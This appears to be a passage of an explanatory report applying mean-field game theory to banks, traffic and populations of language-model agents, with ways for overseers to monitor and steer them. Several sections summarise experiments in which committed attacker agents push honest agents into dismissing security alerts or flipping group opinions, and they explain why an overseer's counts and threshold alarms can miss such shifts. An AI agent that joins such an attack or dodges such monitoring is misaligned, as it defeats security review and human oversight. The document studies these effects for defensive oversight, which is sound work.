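*High-frequency limit of Nash equilibria in a market impact game* (2015) studies a similar tax in a game between two traders. A small tax can sometimes raise revenue and leave both traders better off, even after they pay it. This result does not necessarily hold for a large population.

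Capital rules, which require banks to fund a minimum share of their assets with equity, can cause the forced sales they are meant to prevent. Take a bank with assets of 100, equity of 8 and a required ratio of 8%. If prices fall by 2%, its assets fall to 98 and its equity to 6, so it must sell 23 of its assets to get back to the required ratio. If every bank does this and each 1% of holdings sold lowers prices by 0.1%, prices fall by more than another 2%.

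The banks in *Playing with Fire?* (2024) anticipate this and adjust their investments before they reach the limit. For some parameter values, many of them still break the capital rule at about the same time, and their sales push prices down substantially. Because the risk depends on the parameters, the result supports testing a capital rule on the whole population of banks rather than abolishing it.

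A regulator can also act on the banks directly. In *A Machine Learning Method for Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (2023), a regulator controls one coefficient of an interbank lending model and wants to keep it near a target. When the regulator also wants to limit defaults, its best policy moves the coefficient away from the target to reduce the share of banks that default. Cuchiero, Reisinger and Rigger (2021), in *Optimal bailout strategies resulting from the drift controlled supercooled Stefan problem*, calculate how a central bank can keep defaults below a chosen proportion with the least cash. In their simulations, the central bank's best strategy is to subsidise only banks whose equity lies in a region that changes over time.

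Disclosure can help or do harm, depending on the model. In the interbank model, banks need to know the average level of reserves to decide how much to borrow or lend, so the central bank has to publish it. In the bank-run model, precise public information about B makes everyone run at the same moment, even if the bank is solvent.

Trading halts give people time to think, but traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it. The trade-crowding equation gives an idea of how much faster they sell. If traders expect the market to close at time 1 instead of time 5, with the same penalty for unsold shares, they have 38% of their holdings left at time 0.5 instead of 51%. An unexpected halt avoids this early selling, but a published rule that halts trading after a certain fall in price may not.

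### If AI traders think alike

AI traders could change these results by making agents' errors more similar. If many banks relied on copies of one model, its mistakes would act as common noise. If this raised the shared part of the variance in the interbank model from a quarter to a half, the chance of a system-wide failure would rise from 16% to 32% with a very large number of banks.

In a bank run, depositors' separate judgements can keep them from all withdrawing at once. If they all trust the same AI adviser and it underestimates the bank's assets by 10%, the run in the earlier example starts when B is 1.39 instead of 1.25. Independent errors of the same size would lead some depositors to withdraw too early and others too late.

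More accurate AI traders would not necessarily be safer. In the trade-crowding model, the equilibrium is the wasteful race, and smaller measurement errors bring traders closer to it.

A regulator could look for this similarity without inspecting any trader's model. If 1,000 traders of equal size make independent errors, their average position should fluctuate only about 3% as much as a typical trader's. If a quarter of the variance is shared, the average should fluctuate about 50% as much. From this comparison, the regulator could tell that the traders are moving together, but not whether they share a model or are reacting to the same news.

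## What populations of language-model agents do in experiments

The calculations about AI traders and advisers assume that a simple model can describe how AI agents react to a crowd. Researchers have tested this assumption on populations of LLM agents by measuring the agents' response function and using it to predict what the whole population will do.

### Forecasting an attack before it happens

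In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) gave twelve agents the same security alert about a data transfer. Each agent had to escalate the alert to a human or dismiss it as harmless. All twelve ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. In each round, twelve randomly chosen pairs met. Each agent chose before seeing its partner's choice and remembered its last five encounters. The prompt openly encouraged agents to conform, with a reward of 100 points for matching the partner and a penalty of 50 for differing.

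All the agents were honest for 15 rounds. The experimenters then replaced k of them with a *committed minority*, a group that always takes the same action whatever the others do. These attackers dismissed the alert every time and gave an expert-sounding reason.

The response function g(d) is the average probability that an honest agent dismisses the alert when it remembers d dismissals by its partners. Magistrali and Shani estimated it using only the attack-free rounds. For one version of the alert, in which a minor log line was missing, g was 0.21 with no remembered dismissals and rose with each additional one, to 0.22, 0.27, 0.35, 0.49 and 0.66. The value for five dismissals is based on only 11 decisions.

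Suppose that honest agents dismiss with probability m. A randomly chosen member of the population of N agents then dismisses with probability

φ = [(N − k)m + k] / N.

If the five remembered choices are independent, they include d dismissals with the binomial probability B(d), which depends on φ. The forecast is the value of m that reproduces itself:

m = B(0)g(0) + B(1)g(1) + … + B(5)g(5).

This is the consistency condition of a mean-field game, except that a measured habit takes the place of the best response.

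The main test used a second version of the alert, in which the missing log line had arrived late. Without attackers, agents dismissed this version about 54% of the time. Magistrali and Shani archived their forecasts for two, four and five attackers before running those attacks, and later used the same response function to make forecasts for larger populations.

| Agents | Attackers | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured rate among honest agents |
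|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| 24 | 12 | 0.710 | 0.681 |
| 48 | 16 | 0.656 | 0.626 |
| 48 | 24 | 0.707 | 0.674 |

The first three forecasts had an average error of 0.006. All three passed the test that Magistrali and Shani had set, an error of at most 0.05, but a constant guess of 0.65 would have passed too, with an average error of 0.029. Curves drawn through the results of attacks by one, three and six agents are a better comparison. They had average errors of 0.016 to 0.021, although they used data from attacked populations and the forecasts did not. Some of the forecasts' accuracy was luck, because two errors nearly cancelled. With two attackers, honest agents dismissed more readily than the response function implied but remembered fewer dismissals than the binomial formula implied.

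In the larger populations, every forecast was too high by about 0.03. When half the agents were attackers, the error was about the same with 12, 24 and 48 agents, so it wasn't finite-population error, which would shrink as the population grew. Most of it arose because agents under attack responded to a given number of dismissals differently from agents in the calibration runs. Magistrali and Shani had calibrated on an Apple computer but run the larger tests on Nvidia chips. Recalibrating on the Nvidia chips explained about a quarter of the error.

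Without attackers, the variance of the average dismissal rate fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/N between 12 and 48 agents, as mean-field theory predicts when the agents' noise is independent. But the fluctuations were larger than forecast at every population size.

The method did worse on the alert with the missing log line. After thirty rounds with six attackers among the twelve agents, honest agents were dismissing the alert at a rate of 0.60, compared with a forecast of 0.48. The accuracy of one response function is therefore not enough reason to trust another.

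### What a test of one agent misses

An agent with no partner or history dismissed the two versions of the alert with probabilities of 0.39 and 0.34. In the honest population, the rates were about 0.26 and 0.54, so interaction reversed the order and made the gap several times larger. The small gap for single agents nearly disappeared when the prompt listed the two options in the other order, so an auditor who tested only single agents would have had little reason to expect the populations to differ.

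Testing one agent with invented histories should in principle reveal the same response function, but it overestimated the honest population's dismissal rate by 0.18. The histories that agents produce among themselves differ from invented ones, for example in the order of events and in the agent's own earlier actions.

An overseer can easily intervene by letting agents see one another's reasons, and the effect depends on the baseline. With three attackers and the log line missing, the attack raised dismissals by 21 percentage points when honest agents' reasons were hidden and not at all when they were visible. But visible reasons had already raised the dismissal rate from 26% to 43% before the attack.

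A more careful test used the other alert and continued each population both with and without six attackers. Visible reasons cut the effect of the attack from 14 points to 3, but raised the rate without an attack from 56% to 62%. When random words of the same length replaced the reasons, the rate was 37% without an attack and 51% with one. Magistrali and Shani counted a population as *captured* when at least three quarters of its honest agents had dismissed in their latest choice, for three rounds in a row. Real reasons made agents less sensitive to attackers but left them closer to this threshold, and attackers captured all six populations that saw real reasons and only one of the six that saw random words.

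### After the attackers leave

In the twelve-agent populations, the attack had no lasting effect on the average dismissal rate. When Magistrali and Shani replaced six attackers with honest agents after five rounds, the rate returned to 0.529, the same as before the attack. After thirty rounds of attack, it returned to 0.531, compared with 0.543 before.

Individual runs were less regular. In another test, the experimenters removed the attackers without replacing them, which left six honest agents in each of four populations. All four populations left the captured state within nine rounds and re-entered it about fifty rounds later. Chance can cause this in such a small group, because a population counts as captured when at least five of the six agents dismiss. Even among eight populations of twelve agents that had never been attacked, one met the criterion. An alarm based on such a threshold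 will sometimes go off without an attacker, and the average dismissal rate does not predict when.

### Populations that stay where an attacker leaves them

Other populations do not recover. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 50 agents, each supporting one of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of the other agents' opinions and stated which opinion it wanted to support. It had no memory, and the prompt offered no reward for agreeing. The experiment covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from "pizza" and "pasta" to contested political questions.

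Let x be the first opinion's lead, so a split of 80% to 20% gives x = 0.6. For almost every model and pair, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

1 / (1 + exp(−2c(x + h))),

where c is the strength of conformity and h is a bias towards the first opinion. This is the herding curve from the theory of mean-field games with a bias added, now fitted to real models. If h is zero, the population has two stable resting points whenever c is above 1. With a bias, it needs c above 1 and

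|h| < √(1 − 1/c) − (1/c) artanh √(1 − 1/c).

For c = 2, the limit on h is 0.27. If h is 0.2, an agent facing an even split chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. A population that starts with more than about 29% support for that opinion ends at 99%. One that starts with less ends at 6%, even though every agent in it is biased toward the first opinion.

Google's Gemma 3 27B had two resting points on the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Its populations always moved to "gender self-identification" from an even start, but nearly all stayed with "biological sex classification" when 90% of agents started there. On "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the model moved to renewable energy from every start. More than 60% of the opinion pairs had two resting points for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.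 When De Marzo and colleagues started populations with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, the formula separated the cases that stayed there from those that returned.

De Marzo and colleagues call the disfavoured state "collective misalignment", meaning that a population has settled on a position that its own members lean against. On many of these questions, this does not make the population wrong.

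Committed agents can push a population from one resting point to the other, and the population stays there after they leave. In some cases, a committed group smaller than 10% of the population was enough. In one run, 35 committed agents joined the 50 others and permanently changed the majority on the gender question. On the energy question, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect.

With c = 2 and h = 0.2, the formulas imply that about 20 committed agents could move 50 others away from the opinion they prefer, while three could move them back. An overseer that can add its own agents could therefore reverse such an attack with far fewer agents than the attacker used, but it would first have to notice the attack and know which way the agents lean.

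The mean-field description is slightly inaccurate here because the response function depends on the number of agents as well as the share holding each opinion. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed the same or grew as the population grew, while the bias tended to shrink. This may be because a longer list of opinions takes up more of the prompt.

### Why one study finds one resting point and another finds two

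As in the earlier herding example, a population can have two stable resting points only if the slope of its collective response exceeds 1 somewhere.

In the alert experiment, the fitted slope was about 0.47 at the resting point without attackers and could not exceed 0.90 anywhere. Imitation therefore roughly doubles the effect of a small push, and the population then settles. The interval for the upper limit runs from 0.78 to 1.02, so Magistrali and Shani could not completely rule out a second resting point. De Marzo and colleagues measured a conformity strength above 1 for many models and opinions, which allows two resting points.

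The choice of model probably explains part of this. De Marzo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the alert experiment, conforms relatively weakly. It had only one resting point on the gender question, while Gemma had two.

The experiments also differed in what the agents saw. De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw the whole population, while those in the alert experiment remembered five encounters. If 60% of a population dismisses an alert, a sample of five shows a majority for escalating about 32% of the time. These sampling errors flatten the collective response.

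Randomness in the models' answers may matter too. The temperature was 0.7 in the alert experiment and 0.2 in the other. Magistrali and Shani calculate that lowering their temperature to 0.2 would raise the upper limit on the slope to 1.19, too high to guarantee a single resting point, but they ran no populations at that temperature. De Marzo and colleagues saw little change between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5 in the two models they checked.

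### When a small group is a lottery

A population of agents with short memories can still have two resting points. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied the *naming game* in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In this game, pairs of agents try to choose the same word, and each agent remembers its last few encounters. The rewards were the same as in the alert experiment, but neither word was a better answer. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had earlier shown that LLM populations playing this game develop shared words, along with collective preferences that no single agent has.

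With two words and five remembered encounters, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues measured each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory, then used them to simulate populations too large to run directly. For an infinite population, they derived the rate equation

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting one with memory j. The sum runs over all pairs of memories. The main resting points are full agreement on one word or the other. Both were stable for all eleven word pairs with GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4, but for only two pairs with Llama 3.1 70B. In two other cases neither was stable, and large Llama populations failed to agree, as the equation predicted.

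A large population with two stable states is still predictable if its starting point is known. All these populations started with empty memories, and above a certain size, those that could agree always chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Below it, the same population could settle on either word. Size could also reverse the preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more usually settled on "gay".

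Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains why size matters. In his version of the game, one agent names an object and another remembers the name, with no reward for agreeing. A name chosen by chance becomes evidence for the next agent, which makes that name more likely to come up again. With two names, the chance that the first one wins is approximately

1 / (1 + exp(−bNh/α)),

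where N is the number of agents, h is a small bias towards the first name, b is the number of names in each message and α is how far a listener moves towards what it hears. Suppose that h is 0.01, b is 1 and α is 0.5. The favoured name then wins 54% of the time with eight agents, 88% with 100 and practically always with 800. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, populations of eight varied in whether they settled on "Dog" or "Cat", while populations of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

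Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence that they have reasoned their way to an answer. A small group may agree because of chance events early on, and a large group because of a bias too small to notice in any one agent.

Small groups can also agree when the infinite model predicts they won't. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, measured how often a listener accepts a word it already knows (π) and one it does not (φ). Their mean-field theory predicts agreement when

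3π − 2φ − 1 > 0.

Mistral 7B accepted nearly all known words and almost no new ones, which gives a value of about 2, well inside the region of agreement. Microsoft's Phi-3 14B, at its most random setting, accepted only 30% of known words, which gives −0.1, yet populations of up to 150 Phi-3 agents still reached agreement. De Nobili and colleagues suggest that the boundary becomes sharp only in much larger populations, and that acceptance rates change during the game.

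### A forecast that failed

The clearest failed forecast is in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026). Populations of 32 agents discussed whether claims, mostly about climate, were true, and each agent read only some of the others' messages. Fukushima first measured how single agents running Llama 3.1 8B responded to 31,824 randomised sets of messages. Before running any population, he used these measurements to predict that a wrong consensus would become impossible once agents read messages from fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents on average.

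In 1,414 runs, the correct side won less than half the time in every condition. Even when three quarters of the agents started with the correct answer, that side won 28 to 45% of the time.

The agents responded to messages as measured, but their lean before reading any messages had changed. The average initial lean corresponded to a 72% chance of answering correctly on the claims used for calibration, and to between 54% and 63% on the four claims in the experiment. The same model reproduced the results when it used the right initial lean for each claim.

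This Llama model also tended to agree with claims whether they were true or false. When Fukushima rewrote the four false claims as true denials, populations that had mostly affirmed the false claims affirmed the denials. In a test of only true statements, they would have seemed good at finding the truth.

The same method worked well on another small model, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. It correctly predicted whether there would be one resting point or two in 15 of 16 conditions. In the eleven conditions with two, the predicted tipping point, measured as the share of agents starting with the correct answer, was off by an average of four percentage points. Fukushima had measured the lean separately for each claim, and an overseer would have to do the same for each new question.

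Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, used single-agent measurements to predict a similar tipping point in multiple-choice questions. For four small language models, the predicted point was 36 to 39% of agents starting with the right answer, close to where groups switched from usually ending wrong to usually ending right. Hu treats the predictive model as illustrative, however. Groups that started mostly wrong did no better with 24 agents than with 6. Agents were about 2.2 times as likely to abandon a correct answer when shown a unanimous wrong panel as when shown a mixed one, so an overseer can help somewhat by not making a panel look more united than it is.

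### Rewards, rules and habits

These experiments provide more evidence about imitation than about incentives. Agents in the alert experiment could earn points, so their behaviour can be compared with the best response. If a partner dismisses with probability q, dismissing earns 150q − 50 points on average and escalating earns 100 − 150q. An agent that cared only about points would dismiss whenever q was above one half. With five dismissals in memory, it would almost always dismiss, but the measured rate for the alert with the missing log line was 66%. With none in memory, it would almost never dismiss, but the measured rate was 21%.

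The prompt also told the agents to escalate if material uncertainty remained, so they were not simply playing the game badly. In a separate test, Magistrali and Shani added an explicit rule against dismissing an alert when a required record was missing. Half of the twelve agents were attackers that always dismissed. An honest agent that followed the rule could expect to match its partner in only 5 of 11 encounters, earning about 18 points on average, compared with 32 for dismissing. The rule still outweighed the points for honest agents, which dismissed only 1% of the time when the attackers gave no reasons and 5% when they gave reasons.

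Nothing depended on the points, so it isn't clear what they were worth to the agents. Magistrali and Shani treat them as an instruction rather than a calibrated reward. Populations in the experiments of Tanaka and of De Marzo and colleagues also moved towards agreement without any reward. None of these experiments varied the size of a reward, so we can't tell from them how strongly LLM agents would respond to a toll or a fine. An overseer could find out by measuring a response function that includes the reward as an input.

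Each new model would also need its own measurement. The most recent models in these experiments are from 2025: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. De Marzo and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning and Gemini with reasoning off, and their settings list the lighter Flash-Lite version of Gemini. Most of the other models are older or have at most 32 billion parameters.

Results on model size are mixed. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models within a family tend to conform more, which makes two resting points more likely. But Fukushima, who found that a preference for assertions had misled the 8B model, found no sign of that preference in Llama 3.3 70B, though he tested the larger model only as a single agent.

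The agents in these experiments only chose between two opinions, judged one claim or picked a word, and they could not use tools or plan ahead. The agents in the July 2026 incident could run code and write to a shared message board, so each could change what the others were able to do as well as what they believed.

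## Agents that differ, form networks or carry unequal influence

In the experiments above, each population ran on a single language model, and no agent had authority over another. Deployed AI agents come from several vendors, run different versions and have different tools. Some delegate work to particular agents or create new ones. A standard mean-field model leaves out all of this, but some of these differences matter much less than others.

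### Drivers who ignore the toll

Suppose a share q of the drivers on the two roads don't mind paying the toll of 0.5. They all take the narrow road. The other drivers join them only until half of all drivers are on it, so the share on the narrow road is q or one half, whichever is larger.

Up to q = 0.5, the social optimum remains achievable and the average cost stays at 0.75. At q = 0.8, the average cost is 0.84, so the toll still achieves almost two thirds of the possible saving. Raising it further would have no effect because everyone who responds to tolls is already on the wide road, and the self-correcting toll described earlier would therefore keep rising forever.

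Drivers may also differ in s, the extra travel time they would accept to avoid one unit of toll. When drivers split evenly between the roads, a toll of p keeps those with s above 1/(2p) off the narrow road, so the right toll is p = 1/(2m), where m is the median of s. The overseer needs to know the median, but not which drivers are above or below it.

Such differences average out like independent noise when the overseer knows how common each type is, but not when the share itself is uncertain. If an update to the navigation software makes the share q either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, the expected cost is 0.795, compared with 0.75 at the average share of 0.5. Adding drivers does not reduce this gap.

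An overseer watching the traffic count would get no early warning either. As q, the share of drivers who ignore the toll, rises from 0 to 0.5, the share on the narrow road stays at one half, because each driver who starts ignoring the toll displaces one who still responds to it. The overseer could test for this by raising the toll to 0.8 for a day. The share on the narrow road would then fall to 0.2 if q is 0.2 or less, and to q if it is higher.

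### Several populations

When the types are known, each can have its own distribution. In the version with K populations that Laurière sets out, an agent in population k moves according to

dX = b_k(X, a, m₁, …, m_K) dt + σ_k dW,

and its costs may also depend on all K distributions. In equilibrium, each population's policy is a best response to all K flows, and the policies together reproduce those flows. With infinitely many agents this is an ordinary mean-field game, because the population label can be part of an agent's state. An AI agent that can make payments is then simply in a different state from one that can't.

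The overseer has to know each population's share of all agents, its agents' objectives and how those agents react to each of the other populations. It also has to count each population's actions separately, because if half of all agents take an action, that could be half of each vendor's agents, or all of one vendor's and none of another's.

*Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) shows that the finite-population error depends on the size of each population and on how sensitive agents are to that population. With finitely many states and actions, the error from each population scales as one over the square root of its size. A vendor with 25 agents therefore contributes an error of order 0.2, and one with 10,000 agents an error of order 0.01, before multiplying by the sensitivities. The smaller population adds little error to the forecast if the other agents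 barely react to it.

The mix of types can also determine the number of equilibria. In the earlier herding example, the response function had a slope of 1.5 at an even split for strong conformers (β = 3τ) and 0.5 for weak ones (β = τ). If a share w of the agents are strong conformers, the slope of the combined response is 0.5 + w. At w = 0.4, the population returns to an even split after a disturbance. At w = 0.6, it settles with about 70% of agents on one side or the other. An operator that gradually moves its agents from one version to another could cause this change even if each version had passed tests separately.

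A version's own performance can depend on how many others use it. In the *minority game*, agents repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, consider a population in which weaker agents choose a predictable side with probability ½ + ε. Stronger agents choose the opposite side with probability r. If the stronger agents make up a share f, the population's average lean towards the predictable side is

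2ε(1 − f) − (2r − 1)f.

The stronger agents win while this is positive, which requires f < 2ε/(2ε + 2r − 1). For ε = 0.1 and r = 0.8, the limit is 25%. Above that limit, the stronger agents make their own side the crowded one and stop winning.

In a pilot with eleven agents, a win was worth 1 and a loss −1. A single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent earned 0.11 more per round than the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents around it, a difference within the noise. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six earned 0.33 less than the others. If the six had split between the sides as well as possible, they would have earned 0.36 more. Chong and colleagues ran each mix only one to three times, so the pilot is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the exact threshold. But an operator could not have predicted the result for six Pro agents by testing one.

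### Populations that change

*Mean Field Games with Branching* (2019) studies agents that enter, may produce further agents and eventually leave. As the initial number of agents grows, any one agent's effect on the distribution still becomes negligible, so each can treat the distribution as given.

The assumption that each agent has negligible influence can fail when agents copy themselves quickly. After ten doublings, one agent has become 1,024, which is about 0.1% of a population of a million but about 10% of a population of 10,000. If the copies all follow the original's policy, the original's influence on the smaller population was not negligible.

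Copying can also change the shares of different types before an overseer notices. Suppose a platform has room for a fixed number of agents, and 1% of them ignore its charges. The agents that ignore charges double in number every hour, and the platform shuts down randomly chosen agents to make room. Their share reaches 39% after six hours, 56% after seven and 72% after eight. If the charge works like the toll on the two roads, the overseer's count stays at 50% for six hours and starts to rise only once more than half the agents ignore the charge. Counting new agents separately by type would have revealed the problem in the first hour, and a limit on copying would have prevented it.

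Differences can develop among agents that start out alike. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models agents that meet in pairs and do best if one goes ahead and the other defers. Each agent carries a record of its past actions, which its partner can read with some error. The agent whose record shows it going ahead more often tends to go ahead again, which strengthens that record.

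With one kind of encounter and random pairing, the population splits into lasting leaders and followers when the loop gain

L = βg/γ

exceeds 1. Here β is how strongly actions feed into the record, g is how strongly agents react to a difference between records, and γ is how quickly the record fades. Below the threshold, the variance of the records is proportional to 1/(1 − L), so it is twice as large at L = 0.5 as without feedback, and ten times as large at L = 0.9. The operator of a platform with reputation scores could watch for this growing spread, then make the scores fade faster or harder to read. Puelma Touzel supports the theory with simulations of simple agents, not with language models.

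### Who is tied to whom

An AI agent that sends its work to a named reviewer is not interacting with an average. *Graphon games* are an extension for populations in which the strength of interaction varies from pair to pair. Each agent has a label u between 0 and 1, and a function G(u, v), the *graphon*, gives the strength of the tie between agents u and v. Agent u then responds not to m but to its own weighted version,

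m_u = ∫ G(u, v) m^v dv,

where m^v is the distribution of agent v's state. The rest of the definition stays the same, with one policy and one flow for every label. If G takes only a few values, one for each pair of groups, the result is a game with several populations.

Network ties can make what agents see differ greatly from the population average. Suppose 10% of agents are hubs with ties to everyone, and the rest have ties only to hubs. If half the hubs take some action and nobody else does, the overseer counts 5% of the population taking it, but each ordinary agent sees 50% of its contacts taking it. If agents imitate what they see, a forecast based on the overseer's count would be far too low.

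To account for the network, the overseer has to know the ties between agents. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs. If the overseer can sort them into ten groups, it needs only 55 tie strengths, but it also has to know which group each agent belongs to. An operator can estimate the tie strengths and the group memberships from message logs on its own systems, but not from messages that agents exchange elsewhere.

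Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, tested how well a single-average model works when agents belong to communities. He fitted simple response functions to answers from five labs' language models and used them to simulate populations of up to several thousand agents. When all agents saw the same signal, the model's error fell as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. When the agents in each community shared the same misreading of the signal, only adding communities reduced the error, so in this respect 10,000 agents in 25 communities are about as predictable as 25 independent agents.

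Using a separate average for each community corrected the forecast. These results held for 12 of the 13 sets of responses, and the exception, from GPT-4o mini, improved by less than the test's threshold. The simulated agents followed only the fitted functions, so the test doesn't show whether live agents would also influence one another in ways the functions leave out.

### Sparse networks

Graphons require dense networks, in which each agent has ties to a noticeable fraction of the population. An agent that exchanges messages with only three others does not meet this condition, however large the population is.

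Lacker and Soret (2020), in *A case study on stochastic games on large graphs*, calculate how this weakens the usual guarantee. In their model, each agent's cost rises with how much it moves and how far it ends up from the average of its neighbours. If everyone follows the mean-field policy, an agent with d neighbours can gain at most an amount of order 1/√d by deviating, rather than 1/√N. With all the model's constants set to 1, the bound is 0.87/√d. For an agent with four neighbours, this is 0.43, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the total expected cost in a densely connected population, 0.35. To bring the bound down to a tenth of that cost, each agent needs more than 600 neighbours.

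If only a few agents have few neighbours, the possible gain averaged over all agents can still be small. But in the networks that AI agents form by delegating tasks, most agents may have few neighbours. *Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (2025) finds that both the classical mean-field approximation and its graphon-based extensions are highly inaccurate when a large share of agents have few neighbours.

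Lacker and Soret prove that in sparse networks that look the same from every position, the overall distribution of agents still converges to a definite shape as the network grows, because two randomly chosen agents are usually too far apart to affect each other much. Agents end up more spread out than the mean-field game predicts, since each has fewer neighbours pulling it towards their average.

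*On the unimportance of distant players in sparse stochastic differential network games* (Cirant and Redaelli, 2026) shows that one can predict a single agent's behaviour by modelling only the agents near it and making arbitrary guesses about the rest. Under the paper's conditions, the error shrinks exponentially as the guessing starts farther away.

If each agent in the earlier position example responds to its neighbours' average instead of the whole population's, an error of 1 in what it expects of them changes its choice by 0.25. The same error about their neighbours changes it by 0.06, and about agents five steps away by 0.001. If each agent has four neighbours and the network has no loops, an overseer can therefore predict one agent almost exactly by modelling only the 161 agents within four steps, including the agent itself, however large the population is.

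Neuman and Tuschmann (2026) prove similar results for agents whose objectives all differ in *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*. They also show that combining such local calculations gives an approximate equilibrium for the whole network. Their proofs require influence to weaken as it passes from agent to agent (a contraction condition), as it does in the position example. If agents exaggerate what they hear, a distant event can matter as much as a nearby one.

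To steer the agents, the overseer has to replace the single average with a distribution of neighbourhoods, as *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (2026) does. This distribution gives, for example, the share of agents that have three neighbours, two of them infected. It is still aggregate information, but collecting it requires observing which agents are connected.

### One agent that moves the crowd

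Influence can concentrate in a few agents even when no one assigns it to them. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) studies language-model agents that choose their own connections while answering questions together. In preferential attachment, agents that already have many connections attract more, so a few can become far more influential than the rest.

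If a single agent can move the population distribution by itself, the model needs a *major player*, whose state X⁰ appears in everyone's equations:

dX⁰ = b⁰(X⁰, a⁰, m) dt + σ⁰ dW⁰

dX = b(X, a, m, X⁰, a⁰) dt + σ dW.

The first equation describes the major player and the second a typical member of the crowd. The crowd reacts to any change in the major player, but the major player reacts only to the crowd as a whole. W⁰ therefore acts as common noise, and *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games with a Major Player* (2020) notes that the distribution stays random even in the limit, except in trivial cases.

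If one delivery firm directs 40% of the drivers on the two roads to minimise their average cost, and the rest choose for themselves, the independent drivers all take the narrow road. The firm does best to send half its drivers there too, which brings the share on that road to 0.8 and the population's average cost to 0.84. The firm's drivers have an average cost of 0.9 and the others a cost of 0.8, both lower than the cost of 1 that every driver would have without the firm. But if the firm's planning software fails and sends all its drivers to one road, the share on the narrow road changes to 0.6 or 1, and this change does not average out, however many independent drivers there are.

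An overseer can't treat a major player as part of the average. It has to know that agent's state, objective and likely reaction to the crowd. It may also be able to steer many agents by influencing that one, so the agents that acted as coordinators in the July 2026 incident would have been a natural place to intervene. If the overseer is itself the major player and moves first, Laurière's definition follows the convention that the crowd settles in whichever equilibrium suits the leader best. The overseer should be wary of this assumption. Laurière notes that one can assume the worst equilibrium instead, which is safer when the aim is to prevent harm.

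### Planting agents in the population

An overseer with no major player to work through can add its own agents, much as the Nashville experiment added controlled cars. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (PNAS, March 2026), Fu, Chen and Christakis work out how many agents to add to a network in which people decide whether to cooperate.

Each person has k neighbours and cooperates with either all of them or none. For each neighbour, a cooperator gives up a payoff of c and the neighbour gains b. Now and then, a randomly chosen person copies a neighbour, favouring those with higher payoffs. Without bots, cooperation has the advantage only if b/c is greater than k.

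The overseer then fills a share p of the positions, chosen at random, with bots that never change. *Neutral* bots give their neighbours nothing. *Tit-for-tat* bots give each cooperating neighbour a payoff of b − c, the same as mutual cooperation would, and give defectors nothing. For cooperation to be favoured in the long run, p has to exceed

(kc/b − 1)/(k − 1) with tit-for-tat bots

(kc/b − 1)/((k − 1)c/b) with neutral bots.

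In the main simulations, the network had 800 positions, k was 4 and c/b was 2/7. With these values, the thresholds are about 5% for tit-for-tat bots and 17% for neutral ones. Even neutral bots help, because they separate cooperators from the defectors who would exploit them.

Adding bots increased cooperation until they filled 40 to 50% of the network. The formulas of Fu and colleagues imply that people cooperate 42% of the time without bots, about 55% with the best number of neutral bots and about 78% with the best number of tit-for-tat bots. Beyond the peak, bots separate cooperators from one another and leave defectors with fewer cooperators to copy, so the cooperation rate falls back towards 50%.

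The overseer therefore needs about 40 planted tit-for-tat bots to tip the balance in this network, and more than 300 to get the best result. The calculation assumes that payoffs only slightly affect whom people copy, and the people were simulated. In further simulations, where language models controlled the bots, there was again a minimum number of bots and a best number. Choosing the bots' positions well could reduce both numbers, since in a network with hubs a few planted agents can make up much of what everyone else sees. Fu and colleagues tried placing bots at hubs but leave the best placement as an open problem.

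## Copies of one model, shared errors and collusion

Copies of one AI model are alike and none has a special position, which suits mean-field theory. But the simplest version of the theory also requires their randomness to be independent, and copies that misread the same bulletin make the same mistake. A million copies may then be no more predictable than ten independent agents.

### What it costs to choose alike

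Suppose that N drivers on the two roads each take the narrow one with probability one half, and that any two drivers' choices have correlation r. If r is 0.2, for example, two drivers take the same road 60% of the time instead of 50%. The average travel time is m² − m + 1. Since m averages ½, the average of m² is ¼ plus the variance of m, so

expected travel time = ¼ + Var(m) − ½ + 1 = 0.75 + Var(m).

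Count each driver as 1 on the narrow road and 0 on the wide one. Each choice then has a variance of ¼, and each pair of choices has a covariance of r/4. Adding the N variances and N(N − 1) covariances and dividing by N² gives

Var(m) = 0.25 × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) r].

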